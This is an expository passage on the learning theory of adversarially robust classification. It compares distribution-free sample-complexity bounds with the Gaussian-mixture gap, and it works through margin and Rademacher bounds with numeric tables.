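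In the agnostic setting, RERM may make errors on its own training examples, so the fourth step fails. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead compare each subset's errors with those of the best classifier on the full sample. They also replace the fixed majority rule with a threshold that the learner chooses on held-out data.

The constant 60 makes the lemma weak at ordinary sample sizes. For a linear classifier that separates odd from even digits in MNIST, with V = 785 and all 60,000 training images, the bound on the expected risk is about 78%, even if a perfectly robust linear classifier exists. A bound of 1% would require 4.7 million images. The theorem shows how the required sample size grows with V, but the true constant may be much smaller.

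The same counting argument gives a new condition for proper learning. The projection number of H is the smallest k, with a minimum of 2, such that for any collection of classifiers from H, some member of H agrees with the majority wherever fewer than a fraction 1/k of the collection disagrees. If this number is finite, a proper learner can return that member instead of the majority vote, and needs on the order of (kV log k + log(1/δ))/τ examples in the realizable setting. The class in the 2019 counterexample has no finite projection number. If the collection consists of all the classifiers in a large block, the majority predicts +1 throughout the block with very little disagreement, but every member of H predicts −1 somewhere in it.

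Finite VC dimension is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary. Suppose H contains every possible function, so that V is infinite, and the adversary may replace any input with any other. Then only the two constant classifiers can be robust, and in the realizable setting a single example shows which is right. The 2026 bounds are optimal over all perturbation sets together, but the best sample size for a particular class and perturbation set can be much smaller. Hanneke and Shaeiri list finding a simple formula for that sample size as an open problem.

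### How many robust minimizers, and at what cost

The proofs assume that RERM always finds an exact minimum. Adversarial training of a neural network does not guarantee this, because projected gradient descent can miss the worst perturbation, and the fourth step of the proof then no longer holds. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest combining adversarially trained networks in a similar way to see whether this reduces robust overfitting, but their theorem does not predict the result.

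Exact binomial bagging runs RERM on 2ⁿ subsets, which is infeasible beyond a few dozen examples. A random sample of about V* + log(n/δ) subsets for each vote is enough. The runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel, whereas boosting must proceed in sequence.

Montasser proves that the dependence on V* is unavoidable for learners that can access the class only through RERM. For every V, there are classes with V* = 2^(V+1) − 1 on which any learner that makes fewer than V* calls to RERM can have adversarial risk above 20% with probability at least ⅓, regardless of the number of training examples. For V = 20, V* is about two million. By contrast, ordinary learning can achieve the optimal order of risk with a vote of three classifiers, each with the fewest training errors on a separate set of data.

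If the learner receives fewer than V* classifiers, the lower-bound construction always contains two inputs that need opposite labels, yet each classifier gives both the same label. No combination of the classifiers can then separate the two inputs. A random arrangement of the inputs hides which one should be labeled +1, so the learner can only guess.

The exponential number of calls is a worst case. Linear classifiers would require only on the order of V calls, and a vote is hardly necessary for them because a single run of RERM already learns them robustly. The new theorems matter most for richer classes, where exact RERM is also hardest to compute.

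Some tasks may have no efficient algorithm for robust learning, even though a modest sample contains enough information. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) constructs a task that a simple linear method learns quickly without an adversary, and that an algorithm with unlimited time can learn robustly from a number of examples polynomial in the dimension. The paper proves that statistical query algorithms, which use only averages over the data, as logistic regression and stochastic gradient descent do, need exponentially many averages to learn this task robustly, even when the perturbations are small and each average is extremely precise. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves hardness for all efficient algorithms under a standard cryptographic assumption, using a task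 for which a robust classifier exists that tolerates perturbations about as large as the inputs themselves. Both tasks are artificial, so computational hardness remains only a possible explanation for the vulnerability of image classifiers.

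## Why the Gaussian gap and the distribution-free result are both true

In the two-Gaussian model of 2018, robust learning needs about √d times as many examples as standard learning. The distribution-free theorems of 2026 show that the two need the same number up to a constant factor. Hanneke and Shaeiri call their result "particularly striking" because Schmidt and colleagues had shown that, for specific distributions, robust learning needs more examples. They do not dispute the earlier result, and the two results are compatible.

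Montasser and colleagues had already separated the two questions in 2019. They described the Gaussian gap as an interesting instance but chose to study the worst case over all distributions. One reason they gave is that learning under a specific distribution is harder to characterize. Even without an adversary, picking the classifier with the fewest training errors is not always the best method for a specific distribution.

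### Worst cases over different sets of distributions

Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, write the classical result on standard learning as a minimum over learners of a maximum over distributions. Take a class of VC dimension V and all the distributions that some classifier in the class labels perfectly. Once n exceeds V,

min over learners ( max over distributions ( expected standard risk ) ) ≈ V/n

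up to a constant. The 2026 theorems replace standard risk with adversarial risk and again arrive at about V/n. However, each maximum may occur at a different distribution, so equal maxima do not imply that the two risks are close on any particular one.

The Gaussian theorems have the same form, but they take the maximum only over mixtures of two Gaussians with an unknown mean μ. (The lower bound is for an average over μ, so it also holds for the maximum.) Considering fewer distributions can only make learning easier. Standard learning becomes much easier, since one example is then enough. Robust learning improves less, and the gap is the difference between the two improvements.

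### Linear classifiers in a million dimensions

Linear classifiers with d = 10⁶ features have V = 1,000,001. The table shows how many examples are needed to reach a risk of 1%. The first row leaves out constants, and the last row is the earlier worked case, with σ = 20 and ε = 0.5.

| Data | Standard learning | Robust learning |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee for every distribution | 100 million | 100 million |
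| Rare points far from the origin | 18 million | 18 million |
| Two Gaussian classes | 1 | about 100 |

The guarantee also covers the Gaussian mixture. The two classes overlap, so no classifier is perfect, but the best linear one has an adversarial risk of Φ(−25), or about 3 × 10⁻¹³⁸. This makes the term that Hanneke and Shaeiri add for an imperfect best classifier negligible. With 100 examples, V/n is about 10,000, which is useless as a bound on a probability. The bound becomes informative only above a million examples, and the sample mean is robust with far fewer. The Gaussian lower bound and the distribution-free upper bound therefore do not conflict at any sample size.

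The middle row shows a distribution that is hard for both tasks. It places 95% of the probability on the origin, which always has the label +1. The other 5% is spread evenly over d points, one far out on each coordinate axis, and a coin toss fixes the label of each point in advance. A linear classifier can fit any such labels because every axis has its own weight. A learner can only guess the label of a point that is missing from its sample, so its expected standard risk is at least

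½ × 5% × e^(−0.05n/d)

This falls to 1% at about 18 million examples, with or without an adversary. If the outer points are two million units from the origin, a linear classifier with weights of ±1 and a suitable constant term is robust at every point it labels correctly. The learner still has to guess the labels of unseen points, and it guesses wrong half the time.

With a billion examples, the risk on this distribution is about 5 × 10⁻²⁴. The worst case over all distributions is still at least 0.018%, because a distribution with 0.1% of its probability on the outer points is now harder. A learning curve plots a method's error on one data source against the number of examples. A distribution-free bound describes only the upper envelope of all such curves, and Bousquet and colleagues criticize the PAC framework for this.

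They propose fixing the distribution first and then asking how fast the error falls. They prove that when there is no adversary and the class contains an essentially perfect classifier, the optimal rate for any class of at least three classifiers is exponential, 1/n or arbitrarily slow. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) describes a related result by Hanneke and Xu, who found a fourth possible rate, log(n)/n, for learners that minimize training error. These rates would not reveal the Gaussian gap either, because their constants may depend on the distribution, and for a fixed dimension, needing √d times as many examples only changes a constant.

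### Two well-separated points

No theorem can establish a gap for every distribution. Suppose the data consist of two equally likely points with opposite labels, more than 2ε apart. After eight examples, both points have appeared with probability 99.2%. Their perturbation sets are convex and do not touch, so a hyperplane separates them, and the resulting classifier has zero standard risk and zero adversarial risk. If only one point has appeared, the other could be anywhere, and a linear classifier may get it wrong even without an attack. For this distribution, robust learning therefore needs the same number of examples as standard learning, in any dimension.

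The strongest reason for using Gaussian data is that a gap has to be proved on some chosen distribution. That distribution must meet two conditions, and the Gaussian mixture meets both. First, a robust classifier must exist. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the comparison is otherwise trivial, because no amount of data helps. Second, standard learning must be easy. On a distribution where it already takes 18 million examples, the distribution-free theorems allow a gap of little more than a constant factor.

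The gap can be larger on other distributions. On the parallel line segments that Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri constructed, with ρ = 21 as before, a support vector machine needs about 44,000 examples to reach a standard risk of 1%, ignoring constants. To reach an adversarial risk of 1% in a million dimensions, any learner that returns a linear classifier needs on the order of 100 million examples, which is as many as the distribution-free guarantee allows.

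Real images could resemble the two points, the Gaussian classes or the line segments in this respect. None of these theorems shows which, so the size of the gap for a given dataset has to be measured experimentally.

### Why margin bounds hide the gap

Margin bounds use more information about the data than the VC dimension does, but they do not reveal the Gaussian gap. If every input has length at most ρ and a linear classifier separates the classes with margin γ, the standard bound on the error of a support vector machine is of order

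√( (ρ/γ)²/n )

Schmidt and colleagues apply this to their Gaussian model with σ of order d^(1/4). A typical input then has length of order d^(3/4). The distance between the class mean and the best boundary is √d, and half of the examples have a smaller margin than that. So (ρ/γ)² is of order √d, and the bound requires at least √d examples for standard learning, when one is enough. (The paper prints d^(1/4) for this sample size, but its formula gives √d.)

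In the worked case, inputs have a length of about 20,025 and a margin of about 1,000. The attack reduces the margin to 500 and can increase the length to at most 20,525.

| | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| (ρ/γ)² | 401 | up to 1,685 |
| Examples for a bound of 1% | 4 million | up to 17 million |
| Examples actually needed | 1 | about 100 |

The bound is far too high for both tasks, and it makes robust learning appear to need at most about four times as many samples as standard learning, when the true factor is about 100.

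Sabato, Srebro and Tishby (2012) explain in *Distribution-Dependent Sample Complexity of Large Margin Learning* why even a tight bound can mislead in this way. A bound is tight if some distribution with the given length and margin needs that many examples, but another distribution with the same length and margin may need far fewer.

The choice of learning rule also matters. In *Tight Sample Complexity of Large-Margin Learning* (Sabato, Srebro and Tishby, 2010), the learner may return any weight vector of length at most 1 that leaves the fewest training examples below a fixed margin. For two Gaussian classes with unit noise and means at distance v from the midpoint, this rule needs on the order of d/v² examples with a margin of v/2, up to logarithms. The closed-form risk shows that the sample mean needs only about d/v⁴. In the 2018 model, v is of order d^(1/4), so the large-margin rule needs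 on the order of √d examples and the sample mean on the order of 1.

The margin bound therefore has the right order for this fixed-margin rule, and the rule uses data inefficiently. A single high-dimensional example has such a large norm that a wide range of weight vectors reach the required margin on it. Most of these vectors are almost perpendicular to μ and classify new examples little better than chance. The sample mean also has a large margin on its training example, but it points far enough towards μ to be accurate.

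### Quantities measured on the sample

A bound based on the empirical Rademacher complexity can partly avoid the worst case because it uses the training inputs, and it works fairly well on the two-point data. Let the points be p and −p with ‖p‖₂ = 10, let the weights have length at most 1, and let an ℓ₂ adversary have radius 1. The standard complexity is about 8/√n in any dimension, and the adversary adds at most 0.5/√n. With margins of 10 and 9, the bound on the risk falls to 1% at about 320,000 examples without the adversary and 355,000 with it. Both numbers are much larger than eight but far below 100 million, and the small difference between them is correct in that robustness requires little extra data here.

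For the Gaussian mixture, the same method does not reveal the gap, because the adversary adds less than 3% to the complexity. Chu finds that, under a second complexity measure, the worst-case losses of linear models are never more complex than the ordinary losses. Chu considers this more accurate because perturbations only shift the losses. The shift can still determine whether a classifier works. The table shows average scores in the worked case after training on one example, with the weights scaled to length 1.

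| | Training example | Fresh example |
|---|---|---|
| Without an attack | 20,025 | 50 |
| Under attack | 19,626 | −349 |

The score drops by 19,975 from the training example to a fresh one in both rows. Without an attack, fresh scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 20, so only 0.6% are negative and count as errors. The attack lowers every score by 399, which makes almost every fresh score negative. Complexity measures limit the drop between training and fresh data, but the number of errors also depends on how far above zero the fresh scores were before the attack.

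Sabato and colleagues replace the length and margin with the margin-adapted dimension, the smallest k for which the variances outside the k most variable directions add up to at most γ²k. For Gaussian data and a wider family with independent directions, k gives both upper and lower bounds on the sample size the fixed-margin rule needs. In the worked case, with lengths measured in units of the noise, v = 50, γ = 25 and k is about 1,600.

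Variances alone cannot determine the required sample size for every distribution. The same researchers construct two distributions with identical covariance matrices in which the first feature equals the label. Under one, the fixed-margin rule needs on the order of d examples. Under the other, half of the inputs are zero in every feature except the first. A single such input forces the rule to put all its weight on the first feature, so seven examples are enough with 99% confidence.

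For any distribution, 10,000 fresh test examples are enough to estimate the adversarial risk of a trained linear classifier to within 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence, without using a complexity measure. Repeating the test after training on larger and larger subsets gives a standard and a robust learning curve for the same data source, as in the 2018 experiments on images. These curves measure the gap only for the training methods tested, so another method might need fewer examples.
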